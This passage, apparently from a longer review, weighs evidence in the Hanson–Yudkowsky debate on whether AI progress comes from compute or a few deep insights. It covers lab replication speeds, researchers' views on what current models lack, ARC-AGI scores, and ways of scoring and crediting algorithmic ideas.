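AIs can exchange what they have learned through ordinary text and computer code, without the special language Yudkowsky had expected them to need. This makes content surprisingly easy to copy, even when its owner doesn't want to share it. Hanson had imagined developers sharing content through common standards, not taking it from each other.

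### Who can afford to follow

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate what companies owe to computing power from what they owe to private methods. They collected 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and fitted the formula

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 · log₁₀ C + period + company + remainder

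where *y* is the score, adjusted for guessing, and *C* is the training compute. The period term measures improvements that everyone shares, and the company term measures what a particular developer does better than others. Dividing either term by 0.79 converts it into a number of factors of ten of compute. The term for the latest period is 0.69, so shared progress was worth 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5 times as much compute. Microsoft's company term is 1.41, which makes it about 60 times as efficient as a typical small developer.

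Each company's term covers anything the company does consistently, including training on the output of a stronger model, so a factor of 60 doesn't necessarily mean that some companies have valuable methods that haven't spread. Microsoft trained its small Phi models largely on synthetic text, and Epoch AI mentions them as an example of how much compute such text can save, so some of Microsoft's advantage may come from distillation. The estimates for the leading labs are very uncertain. OpenAI's term corresponds to roughly a tenfold advantage, but the error range includes no advantage.

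Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of the best models' performance to compute. They conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without better access to it. This is probably broadly right, but the percentage is less certain, because the researchers had to use outside estimates of compute for several closed models and left out reasoning models. Their comparison also exaggerates how much the best models' compute grew, because it starts with Llama 2 even though GPT-4 was already available.

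Matching an old result takes much less compute than achieving it first. In the same data, the compute that major developers needed for a fixed, modest score fell 50-fold. Cottier estimated that the final training run cost $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B two years later, partly because chips had improved. Including experiments and failed runs, the estimates were $49 million and $6 million. This helps explain how Chinese companies can stay within a few months of the leaders despite American restrictions on selling them advanced chips.

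Even so, few organisations can match new capabilities. Cottier was 85% confident that in the two years after GPT-3, every publicly known model of its kind involved a company with machine-learning research and more than $10 million. In 2026 the group is still small. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists seven key open-weight releases between July 2025 and August 2026, six of them from two Chinese companies, Moonshot and Zhipu. Serving a model to customers also takes chips. *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity.

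Compute alone isn't enough, however. Amazon is one of the world's largest owners of data centres, but its best open model is about three months further behind than Moonshot's. Rivals may also be unable to buy or copy some advantages. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs could keep an edge by training their models directly on user feedback, which a company with few users can't collect.

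### Easy to copy, hard to count

The record is evidence against the idea that one team could keep a major discovery to itself for long. Rivals matched GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1, and they matched o1 fastest even though OpenAI had disclosed little about its method. But people did most of the research when OpenAI held these leads. In the "foom" scenario, a single AI leaves everyone else behind within weeks, so a three-month lead would be more than enough.

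Fast copying is consistent with Yudkowsky's other claim, that progress depends on a few deep insights, and if anything supports it. As a member of the Jane Street audience had observed, a short idea leaks more easily than a mass of details. The central idea of reasoning training, to reward a model for correct answers, takes one sentence to explain. If o1 had depended on a thousand separate tricks, DeepSeek would have had to find or steal many of them in four months.

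Details are not always hard to copy, which weakens the argument that quick replication points to a few large insights. Developers publish many details, and engineers take others to new jobs. A company that distils a rival's model benefits from the details without learning what they are. Quick replication is therefore compatible with many small insights as well as a few large ones.

The reason for each follower's delay is more informative than the length of the delay. Meta and most others who wanted their own GPT-3 needed chips and experienced engineers, which supports Hanson's view. DeepMind and Google needed to be convinced of an idea, which supports Yudkowsky's. DeepSeek already had the algorithm for R1 but didn't finish the large base model it used until December 2024. It released R1 less than a month later.

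A lab could also copy an idea without benefiting from it. The transformer paper was public in 2017, but only a few companies could afford to test the design at the scale of GPT-3.

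## Researchers who say a major insight is still missing

In 2011 Yudkowsky was estimating how many insights nobody had found yet, and that number can't be measured from past progress. The main evidence is the judgement of experienced researchers, and several of the most distinguished say that today's models lack something basic that more computing power won't supply. But they disagree about what is missing, one won't say what he thinks it is, and some have a stake in the answer because they have founded companies to look for it. Many researchers who expect present methods to be enough also have a stake, because they work for companies that sell them.

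### Sutton and the bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) is the classic argument for general methods and plenty of computing power. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew the lesson from 70 years of AI research. He thought researchers had missed it because they planned as if computing power would stay the same. When computing power is fixed, building in human knowledge is one of the only ways to do better. But computing keeps getting cheaper, and before long a general method such as search or learning overtakes the one built on human knowledge. Sutton advised researchers to build in ways of making discoveries rather than what people had already discovered.

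Like Hanson, Sutton credits computing power, but he rejects hand-entered knowledge of the kind in Cyc. He favours a few general methods, as Yudkowsky expected.

Many people cite Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" in defence of large language models. In 2025 Sutton told Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, that he wasn't sure the models were an example of the lesson, because they use enormous amounts of human knowledge as well as computation. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another example of the bitter lesson.

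Sutton's main objection is that a language model learns what a person would say, not what will happen. An animal acts, sees the result, and adjusts if the result surprises it, whereas a language model in use doesn't change its parameters. He thinks this matters because the world is too big for anyone to teach a machine everything in advance. A new employee, for example, has to learn what their particular clients want. He also said the field has no good automatic way to make lessons from one situation carry over to another. Researchers adjust their systems by hand until the systems generalise well, and training a network on something new often damages what it already knew.

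Patel suggested that imitating people could give a model a good starting point for learning from experience. Sutton answered that starting from human knowledge had always turned out badly in practice, because people become attached to it. Reasoning training is evidence against this, since reinforcement learning worked on language models only after training on human text had made them good enough to succeed sometimes. Sutton also admitted that the success of neural networks at language had surprised him.

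He has a better case about learning on the job. *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, 张's Chinese report on a discussion Patel hosted in September 2026, summarizes how Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at Baseten, sees the problem. After hundreds of small updates, ordinary fine-tuning makes a model lose abilities it learned earlier. Reinforcement learning does less damage because it changes the parameters very little, but for the same reason it adds little new knowledge. O'Neill's example of a partial solution was Composer, a model from the coding company Cursor. Cursor tests an updated version every five hours and releases it only if the score has improved.

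Sutton has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he thinks language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence and considers the forgetting "totally curable". The company aims to build a trillion-parameter mind that runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses.

### Sutskever and the age of research

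Ilya Sutskever helped to create AlexNet and GPT-3, and was OpenAI's chief scientist before he co-founded Safe Superintelligence. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever*, that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He said companies liked scaling because it was a low-risk way to invest, and they all ended up doing the same thing. He did not believe that a hundred times more scale would transform everything, so the field was going back to research, "just with big computers". After some readers took this to mean that progress would stall, he clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary*, 2025).

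He thinks models generalise far worse than people do. He compared two students, one who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and one who does well after 100 hours. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and he thinks models resemble the first. He suggested that developers may unintentionally make this worse by designing training tasks that look like the tests they want their models to do well on.

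Sutskever accepts that evolution largely explains why people learn vision and movement quickly, since both mattered to our ancestors for hundreds of millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and these are far too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He infers that people have a better way of learning, based on some general principle.

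He said he had opinions about what the principle was but couldn't discuss them. His company had raised $3 billion by then, so secrecy makes commercial sense, but nobody outside can judge the idea. He also said that neurons may do more computation than people think, which could be an obstacle. If so, part of what models lack would be computing power after all. He guessed that a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away.

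Sutskever doubts that finding such a principle requires the largest computers. AlexNet used two GPUs, and he said no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64. Patel pointed out that the transformer became the standard only after people tested it with more and more compute, and Sutskever agreed. A small laboratory might therefore be unable to tell an idea like the transformer from a bad one.

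### Children, brains and simple methods

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, makes a similar comparison with people, pointing out that a teenager learns to drive after a few hours of practice. He thinks machines need a world model, a network that predicts the consequences of possible actions, so they can try out a plan internally before acting. His version would predict an abstract summary of what comes next instead of every pixel or word, because most of that detail is unpredictable and doesn't matter.

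The driving example is weaker than it looks, because learner drivers have had years of practice at seeing and moving before their first lesson, along with whatever evolution gave them. Sutskever remembers being excited about cars at five, and is fairly sure he could already recognise them well enough to drive.

Steven Byrnes, who thinks the efficiency of language models has improved less than most estimates suggest, goes further than LeCun and predicts in *Foom and Doom* (2025) that researchers will discover a fairly simple learning method similar to the one he believes the human cortex uses. He expects it to need very little compute and to go from unimpressive to superhuman with little further research. His view is the closest modern equivalent to Yudkowsky's in 2008.

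The brain proves that a learner can manage with far less data than a language model uses, but its method could still be complicated, because the genome has room for a very long list of special rules. Sutton, Sutskever, LeCun and Byrnes all appeal to brains or animals in some way, so their agreement that something is missing rests partly on the same argument.

### What a survey of AI researchers found

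The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field. According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce artificial general intelligence.

According to AAAI (2025), 475 people took part. Two-thirds worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Respondents could skip topics, and only about 55% answered the questions on reasoning, so the 76% may also be based on far fewer than 475 people. University researchers may see the models' limits more clearly because they don't sell the models, but they also have less access to unreleased ones.

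The question covers all current approaches, not just language models, and does not define "scaling" or "current". Someone would answer "unlikely" whether they expected to need ten deep insights or a thousand small improvements, so the result provides little evidence about the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky.

In the same survey, 62% of those who answered the questions on reasoning thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning models were new. Language models have since solved research problems in mathematics that people had failed to solve for decades. Developers do use symbolic programs to check proofs, but the ideas come from a neural network, which is hard to reconcile with the majority's estimate.

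### Researchers who expect faster progress

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, November 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind disagreed about whether AIs could improve themselves enormously using a fixed amount of computing power and a roughly fixed amount of human data. Erdil thought this was 10% to 20% likely within three years, and his median date for full automation was 2040. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. He expected AIs to take over AI research, most likely in 2027, after which weaknesses such as the need for so much data would "melt away".

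So Kokotajlo doesn't think today's methods are good enough. With compute and human data held fixed, nearly all the progress would have to come from better methods, so his forecast can be right only if a great deal is left to discover. He differs from Sutskever mainly in expecting AIs to soon do much of the discovering.

Patel reached a similar position after changing his mind. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) was puzzled that companies were paying to teach models one skill after another, such as how to use Excel. He argued that this approach would be "doomed" if a human-like learner were close. Less than a year later, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AIs to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years.

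Patel was persuaded by the progress of models in mathematics, since they couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that there was very little evidence that such systems could ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel answered that the models had solved the problem without that ability, and that AI research needs it less than mathematics does. He wrote that deep learning has not required much new theory, and that its progress comes largely from connecting existing ideas and testing them persistently. One of his examples was the transformer, which the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented two years earlier.

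Patel (2026) still thinks the models lack something. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he remarked that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. He said one of the main differences between people and current AIs is that people can quickly master unfamiliar video games.

O'Neill, the Baseten researcher, was less sure that AIs will find what is missing. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, he asked how far the transformer with reinforcement learning is from the best learner that could run on a chip. 张 reports that he compared AI progress to Moore's law, a smooth curve that depended on many separate breakthroughs. If AI needs another breakthrough and present systems can't supply it, progress could stop. His example of a breakthrough was GPT, which began when Alec Radford at OpenAI chose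 to predict the next token in large amounts of text while DeepMind was trying to solve intelligence through games. O'Neill called this a leap of human intuition, not the result of optimising a known target. The NanoGPT speedrun gives some support to his worry, because the agents in it improved the record without finding any fundamentally new method.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who took part in the same discussion, expected AIs to surpass top experts at all computer-based work in perhaps three to four years. He too thought models still had worse judgement than people in some areas.

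### Claims that later results tested

Forecasts like these will take years to check, but some sceptics have named particular tasks that models couldn't do. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) complains that when AI performs such a task, sceptics pick another and deny ever having doubted the first. Test scores recorded before and after AI learns to do a task make such denials harder.

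François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure how well a system copes with problems it hasn't practised. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver studies a few before-and-after pictures made of coloured squares, works out what changed, and draws the missing picture for a new case. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% that May. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

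ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games without instructions, so a player must work out the rules and the aim by trying things. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve every game and the leading models scored below 1%. Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

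These results are strong evidence against the view that such tasks were out of reach for systems descended from language models. They also weaken part of Sutton's criticism, because a model must notice what its actions do and change its plan to do well at these games. But it can do this by keeping notes in its working text while its parameters stay fixed, so the games don't test whether it can learn permanently. The games are also much smaller than most commercial video games. Erdil didn't expect AIs that could beat any game on the online store Steam until 2027.

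The scores don't show how the developers achieved them. OpenAI and Anthropic may have used more compute and extensive practice on similar puzzles, which would fit Hanson's view. They may instead have found a new idea and kept it secret, in which case the sceptics were right that something was missing and wrong only about how long it would take to find. Two companies did well within months of the test's release, which suggests that any such idea was not confined to one laboratory. The difference between 70.3% and 100% also shows that the software around a model can matter a lot. An open-weight model with similar scores and a fully published training method would be much more informative, because other researchers could remove one part at a time to see which ones it needed.

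## What should count as a deep insight, and how the score changes with it

Researchers who think today's models lack something basic rarely say how large or new an idea would have to be to count as the missing piece. In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that an insight is knowledge that saves work on a range of problems, but neither said how much work it must save, how wide the range must be, or whether an idea that clearly builds on earlier ones qualifies. The score for the same history varies widely depending on the answers.

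### Six tests

When people call an idea a deep insight, they usually mean some mixture of six things. The table gives a strict and a loose version of each. The thresholds of two and ten are arbitrary.

| Test | Strict version | Loose version |
|---|---|---|
| Size of gain | Worth at least ten times the compute in large training runs | At least twice the compute |
| Simplicity | One sentence states the idea, and it works without many supporting parts | One sentence states the idea |
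| Novelty | No earlier work contains its main parts | Nobody had combined the parts or shown that they work |
| Generality | Helps with many tasks and several kinds of data | Helps with many tasks |
| Necessity | Nobody knows another way to get similar results | Nobody had another way at the time |
| Value without more compute | At least a tenfold gain at 10¹⁵ FLOP, a tiny training run | At least a twofold gain |

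The necessity test concerns whether a different idea would have worked, not whether someone else would soon have had the same idea.

In the next table, "Strict" means an idea passes both versions of a test, and "Loose" means it passes only the easier one.

| Idea | Size | Simplicity | Novelty | Generality | Necessity | Small-scale value | Strict passes | Loose passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
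| Backpropagation | Strict | Strict | Loose | Strict | Strict | Strict | 5 | 6 |
| Transformer | Strict | Loose | Loose | Strict | Loose | Loose | 2 | 6 |
| Next-word pretraining | Strict | Strict | Loose | Strict | Loose | No | 3 | 5 |
| Model-and-data rebalancing | Loose | Strict | Loose | Loose | No | No | 1 | 4 |
| Mixture of experts | Loose | Loose | Loose | Strict | No | No | 1 | 4 |
| Reasoning training | Strict | Strict | Loose | Loose | Loose | No | 2 | 5 |

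Several of these scores are judgement calls, but backpropagation is easy to score. It works out how each parameter contributed to a network's error, starting at the output and moving back through the layers. The obvious alternative is to change one parameter at a time, running the network again after each change to see whether the error falls. With a billion parameters, that takes a billion runs for one round of corrections. Backpropagation gets all the corrections with about as much compute as two runs, so its gain is roughly 500 million. For a network with only 1,000 parameters, the gain is still about 500.

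Backpropagation fails only the test of strict novelty, because it applies a rule from calculus. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* notes that researchers discovered early versions of it many times before it came into general use in the mid-1980s. Predicting the next word is older still. Claude Shannon showed in 1948 that statistics could do this for English, and Jeffrey Elman proposed using recurrent networks for it in 1990. Next-word prediction gets no credit at small scale because a run of 10¹⁵ FLOP can train a model of only about three million parameters, far too small to learn much that carries over to other tasks.

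The transformer narrowly misses a strict pass at small scale, with a gain of about six. It would pass if judged at 10¹⁶ FLOP instead, where the fitted curves from the MIT experiments put its gain above ten. Whether it was necessary is harder to judge. Some commentators think that without the transformer, language models would have stalled at the size of the recurrent networks of the time. Others reply that attention was already a popular addition to LSTMs, so we can't simply assume that researchers would have failed to develop it. The later success of xLSTM, a recurrent design that keeps up with transformers as compute grows, suggests that another route existed, although its developers borrowed the transformer's arrangement of layers.

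If developers had lacked mixture of experts or the corrected balance between model size and data, they could have made up for it by buying several times more compute. They now often train small models on far more text than that balance implies, because small models cost less to run.

Reasoning training passes the size test because its gain is about tenfold, though estimates vary widely. Karpathy, whom Willison quotes, wrote that it improved ability so much per dollar that it used up compute the labs had intended for pretraining. He thought it explained most of the progress in 2025, when models stayed about the same size.

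None of the six ideas passes every strict test, because all of them fail on novelty. But the strict novelty test would also rule out Yudkowsky's own example of a deep insight, the Bayes net, which builds on an eighteenth-century theorem and on causal diagrams that the geneticist Sewall Wright drew in the 1920s. If we drop that test, only backpropagation passes the other strict tests. If a loose pass on all six tests is enough, the transformer also qualifies. Four ideas qualify if they need only five loose passes, and all six ideas qualify if they need only four.

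The definition both men accepted comes closest to combining size with generality. Backpropagation, the transformer and next-word pretraining meet strict versions of both criteria. But Yudkowsky's estimate of about ten covered only insights still missing in 2011, which excludes backpropagation because it was in textbooks long before. Of the three, only the transformer clearly counts towards his ten. Next-word pretraining also counts if the insight was that prediction leads to general ability, rather than just the idea of predicting words.

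### Dividing the credit

The six tests don't measure how much of AI's progress came from ideas and how much from computing power, but the figures in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* give a rough estimate. Training compute grew by about seven orders of magnitude over roughly the decade to 2023, and better methods contributed another factor of 3,360, or about 3.53 orders of magnitude. The transformer's factor of 352 is 2.55 orders of magnitude, which is 72% of the progress in methods (2.55/3.53) but only 24% of the total (2.55/10.53). Yudkowsky's supporters can cite the 72% and Hanson's the 24% while agreeing on every measurement.

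Even the 24% isn't the only possible answer, because the transformer's gain depends on how much compute its users have. Suppose that *f*(C) is the gain at compute C. If developers increase their compute from C₀ to C₁ and also switch to the transformer, the total gain is

(C₁ / C₀) × f(C₁)

If we add the compute first, we credit it with C₁/C₀, or 10⁷, and credit the transformer with f(C₁), or 352. If we add the transformer first, we credit it only with f(C₀), its gain in a small run. We then credit compute with the increase in that gain at larger scale, because the added compute made it possible.

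At about 10¹⁵ FLOP, seven orders of magnitude below the 2023 scale, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer. Later refinements to the transformer account for a factor of about 1.33, which leaves about 6 for the original design. The original design's share of total progress falls from 24% to 7%.

| Source of progress | Orders of magnitude | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | 7.00 | 66% |
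| Transformer, gain in a small run | 0.77 | 7% |
| Transformer, extra gain that comes with scale | 1.77 | 17% |
| Corrected balance of model size and data | 0.57 | 5% |
| Everything else | 0.42 | 4% |

The transformer and compute jointly produce the 17%, just as a field's length and width jointly determine its area. Averaging over both orders would give the transformer 16%, but that is a convention, and the experiments give no reason to prefer it to the others. The gain from correcting the balance of size and data also depends on scale. Methods as a whole account for between 11% and 34% of the progress, depending on how the shared credit is assigned, and compute accounts for the rest. All the uncertainty in the extrapolated gains also carries over to these percentages.

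Cheaper hardware explains only about two of the seven orders of magnitude by which compute grew. MIT FutureTech estimate that a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of a current frontier model's, would have cost $12 billion in 2012 and costs $105 million in 2026, a 114-fold fall. Most of the remaining growth came from companies spending more, partly because the methods had begun to give good returns. Hanson's explanation, falling hardware costs, fits the decades before 2012 much better than the years since.

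Conversely, MIT FutureTech argue that researchers with more computing power would have found the remaining ideas sooner, because impressive results would have shown them which directions were promising and attracted more people and money.

Yudkowsky objects to dividing up credit for a different reason. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), an exchange about how suddenly AI might advance, he denies that an AI with 19 of 20 critical insights would have 95% of the final system's intelligence. He challenges readers to name an older business, now worth a tenth as much as Amazon, whose founder had nearly all of Jeff Bezos's ideas. He also points out that AlphaGo added very little to existing techniques but broke the trend in Go. If all 20 insights are necessary, the last one found seems responsible for all the progress, although each of the others mattered just as much.

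Language models partly fit this picture. Reinforcement learning would have achieved almost nothing for DeepSeek's R1-Zero without pretraining. But when Vaswani and colleagues weakened one part of the transformer at a time, translation quality usually fell by only a point or two, so in that system at least, having most of the parts gave most of the performance.

### How others have scored the question

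The 2023 review *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* is the most thorough attempt to score the debate. For each claim, the reviewer considered whether later events would have been more surprising to someone who believed Hanson or to someone who believed Yudkowsky. Hanson came out a little ahead overall.

The reviewer thought the result was clear on computing power, where Yudkowsky seemed "quite wrong". The main example was AlexNet. The reviewer argued that its most important feature was code that ran on graphics chips, which let its creators train a much larger network in a week. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Distributed Training Interactive Simulator* adds that AlexNet's creators suggested they could get better results just by waiting for faster chips and bigger datasets.

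The reviewer listed the dispute over insights as hard to call because the answer depends on what the dispute is about. In the reviewer's view, Hanson is ahead if it is about the work needed to build a powerful AI, since progress seems to come from many small improvements. Yudkowsky is ahead if "few insights" means that the finished system will have a simple design, although he never clearly predicted this.

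A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* disputed the point in Hanson's favour. They argued that the key insight of the transformer was very simple, and that GPT-4 differed from GPT-3 mainly in its compute and the engineering needed to use it. They bet that within two or three years, a system with extremely simple code would match GPT-4's performance and efficiency, and that "0 to 2 concrete insights" would separate it from GPT-3. They reasoned that the first system to reach a new level often contains many hacks that developers later remove.

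The forecast was fairly accurate. A little over a year later, Meta matched GPT-4 with Llama 3.1 405B, a plain transformer that probably used more compute than GPT-4. DeepSeek V3 needed much less compute but had a longer list of changes, including mixture of experts. However, the forecast supports Yudkowsky less than it seems to. If hardly any new ideas separate GPT-3 from a much better model, something else must explain most of the improvement, and the obvious candidates are compute and data. Few insights may be enough to build a system because insights contribute little to each step.

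Other readers thought the review was too kind to Hanson. One argued that his view ruled out deep learning, because he expected people to engineer many separate skills and admired Cyc for that reason. Another thought Yudkowsky had made major mistakes, such as dismissing large, simple neural networks, but that his arguments could be repaired. This reader didn't know how to defend Hanson's arguments. In another discussion, Davis counted Hanson's predictions about Cyc and raw data against him, and language models have clearly contradicted the one about Cyc. Another commentator thought deep learning had contradicted both men in different ways, so it made little sense to place it on a line between them.

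One reader also partly defended Yudkowsky's guess that a desktop computer from 2008 could run a human-level mind. The reader argued that since a laptop can run a language model, thinking takes little compute, and finding the right parameters takes much more. The reviewer replied that models small enough for a laptop were much worse than the best ones, and that a mind also has to learn. The reply seems right about what Yudkowsky claimed, but the distinction between running a model and training it is useful because nearly all the estimates of progress in methods concern the compute needed for training.

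Both debaters have since added to their positions. According to a passage the review quotes, Yudkowsky thinks recent results depended on huge compute because of the "cognitive limitations of the researchers rather than a basic fact about computer science". That may be true, but it is hard to test because any amount of reliance on compute would be consistent with it.

Hanson wrote in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* (2018) that one large advance such as AlphaGo Zero should barely change estimates of how uneven progress is, just as one large earthquake barely changes estimates of how earthquakes vary in size. Two big advances in a row would be stronger evidence. The transformer and GPT-style pretraining arrived within about a year of each other, so they might qualify. But Hanson didn't say how big an advance must be or what counts as "in a row", so his supporters can reasonably deny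 that they do.

One commenter on the review compared this kind of prediction to astrology, which they described as the skill of writing things that readers will later interpret as correct. The commenter suggested that if people still argue seriously about whether a prediction came true after its date has passed, it may not have been a forecast at all. Davis likewise cautioned that deciding afterwards whose worldview seems to fit events better is not the same as checking a forecasting record. These concerns apply to both men's statements about insights, because neither defined what he was counting as one.

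### Sending chips or papers back to 2008

A reader of the review proposed a thought experiment that avoids dividing up the credit. Someone sends either a shipment of NVIDIA's H100 chips or the transformer paper, with some other papers from the past decade, back to 2008. The reader thought that people with the chips might eventually invent the transformer, but that people with the papers would get far quickly, even on 2008 hardware. The reviewer sided with Hanson on compute but would probably have preferred the transformer paper too.

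The MIT team's curves give a rough idea of what the chips would achieve. Ten thousand H100s can perform about 10²⁵ FLOP in a month. If researchers in 2008 used all of it to train an LSTM, the best language network they had, the LSTM would only match a modern transformer trained with about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is more than GPT-2 used but about a seventieth of what GPT-3 used. The calculation extends the curves far beyond the tested range. It also assumes that the researchers would keep using the LSTM, though with so much computing power they would surely look for a better design.

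The papers would need a computer to match. From 2004 to 2008, the world's fastest was IBM's BlueGene/L, a $290 million machine in a laboratory that worked on nuclear weapons. Dynomight estimates that GPT-2 took about 10²¹ FLOP to train and divides this by the machine's speed in late 2005:

10²¹ / (2.8 × 10¹⁴ per second) ≈ 41 days

The estimate of 41 days could be anywhere from 8 to 103 days, depending on which published figures for GPT-2 are used. It also assumes that the computer runs at full speed. At 25% of full speed, the rate MIT FutureTech assume for a supercomputer from 2012, the 41 days would become more than five months.

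The reader who proposed the experiment also guessed that people in 2008 could have trained GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model from 2021, within a year. Training GPT-J took about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP. Even after a further doubling of its speed, BlueGene/L would have needed about 310 days at full speed, or more than three years at 25% of full speed. It would have needed over 5,000 years to train a frontier model of 2026. So the papers could have brought GPT-2 forward by a decade, but they couldn't have produced anything like today's best systems without much better hardware.

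Training text might have been another obstacle in 2005, though a large company, at least, could have collected plenty. In 2006 Google released counts of word sequences from about a trillion words of web text. One of Dynomight's readers doubted that there was enough text in 2005 because GPT-2 learned from 40 gigabytes of web pages chosen with the help of Reddit, which had only just started.

A parcel containing only "Attention Is All You Need" would have been much less useful. The paper relies on residual connections, layer normalisation and the Adam method of adjusting parameters, all of which other researchers published after 2008. Its results are also about translation, and would not have persuaded anyone to spend months of a supercomputer's time on imitating web pages. Dynomight thinks the more important obstacle was that nobody knew how good language models could become or what they would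 cost. Dynomight imagines a future civilisation that has forgotten everything about these models except that 10²¹ FLOP and a great deal of text will produce a useful one, and expects its engineers to build one on weaker computers than people actually used. By this account, the most valuable idea to send back would have been that a useful language model was possible with about that much computation and text.

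The result depends heavily on the year. In 1946 the transformer paper would have been worthless. MIT FutureTech estimate that a frontier training run on ENIAC, the first programmable electronic computer, would have cost 70 million times the world's current annual output. Hackaday's *Training A Transformer With 1970s-era Technology* (2026) describes a hobbyist who trained a transformer on a PDP-11 minicomputer, but at that scale it is a curiosity. By 2012 a large company or a government could have afforded a frontier run. The Decoder's *GPT-4 could have been trained on 2012 GPUs* reports a similar result from Epoch AI's simulator, that developers could have trained a model of GPT-4's size on older hardware at a much higher cost. Hardware held AI back for most of the twentieth century, and ideas and confidence became more important as hardware improved.

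### Ideas that nobody counts

Anyone who scores the debate now already knows which ideas worked at scale. In a reply to comments on the 2023 review, the reviewer suggested that Yudkowsky seemed to expect people to recognise a deep insight in advance, and doubted that they usually can. Recognising one early is especially difficult when its benefits grow with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* raises the possibility of methods that make small models worse and large ones better. A researcher with a small computer would discard such a method, so histories of AI would leave it out.

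The usual measure can also miss small ideas, because it counts only saved arithmetic. The MIT team notes that a newer form of normalisation saves little compute but makes training more stable and reliable. FlashAttention, a faster way for chips to calculate attention, saves time and energy without changing the number of operations, so it gets no credit, and neither do techniques for splitting one model across thousands of chips. Such ideas fail the size test in the table above, but some might pass the necessity test, because a huge training run that breaks down halfway produces nothing useful.
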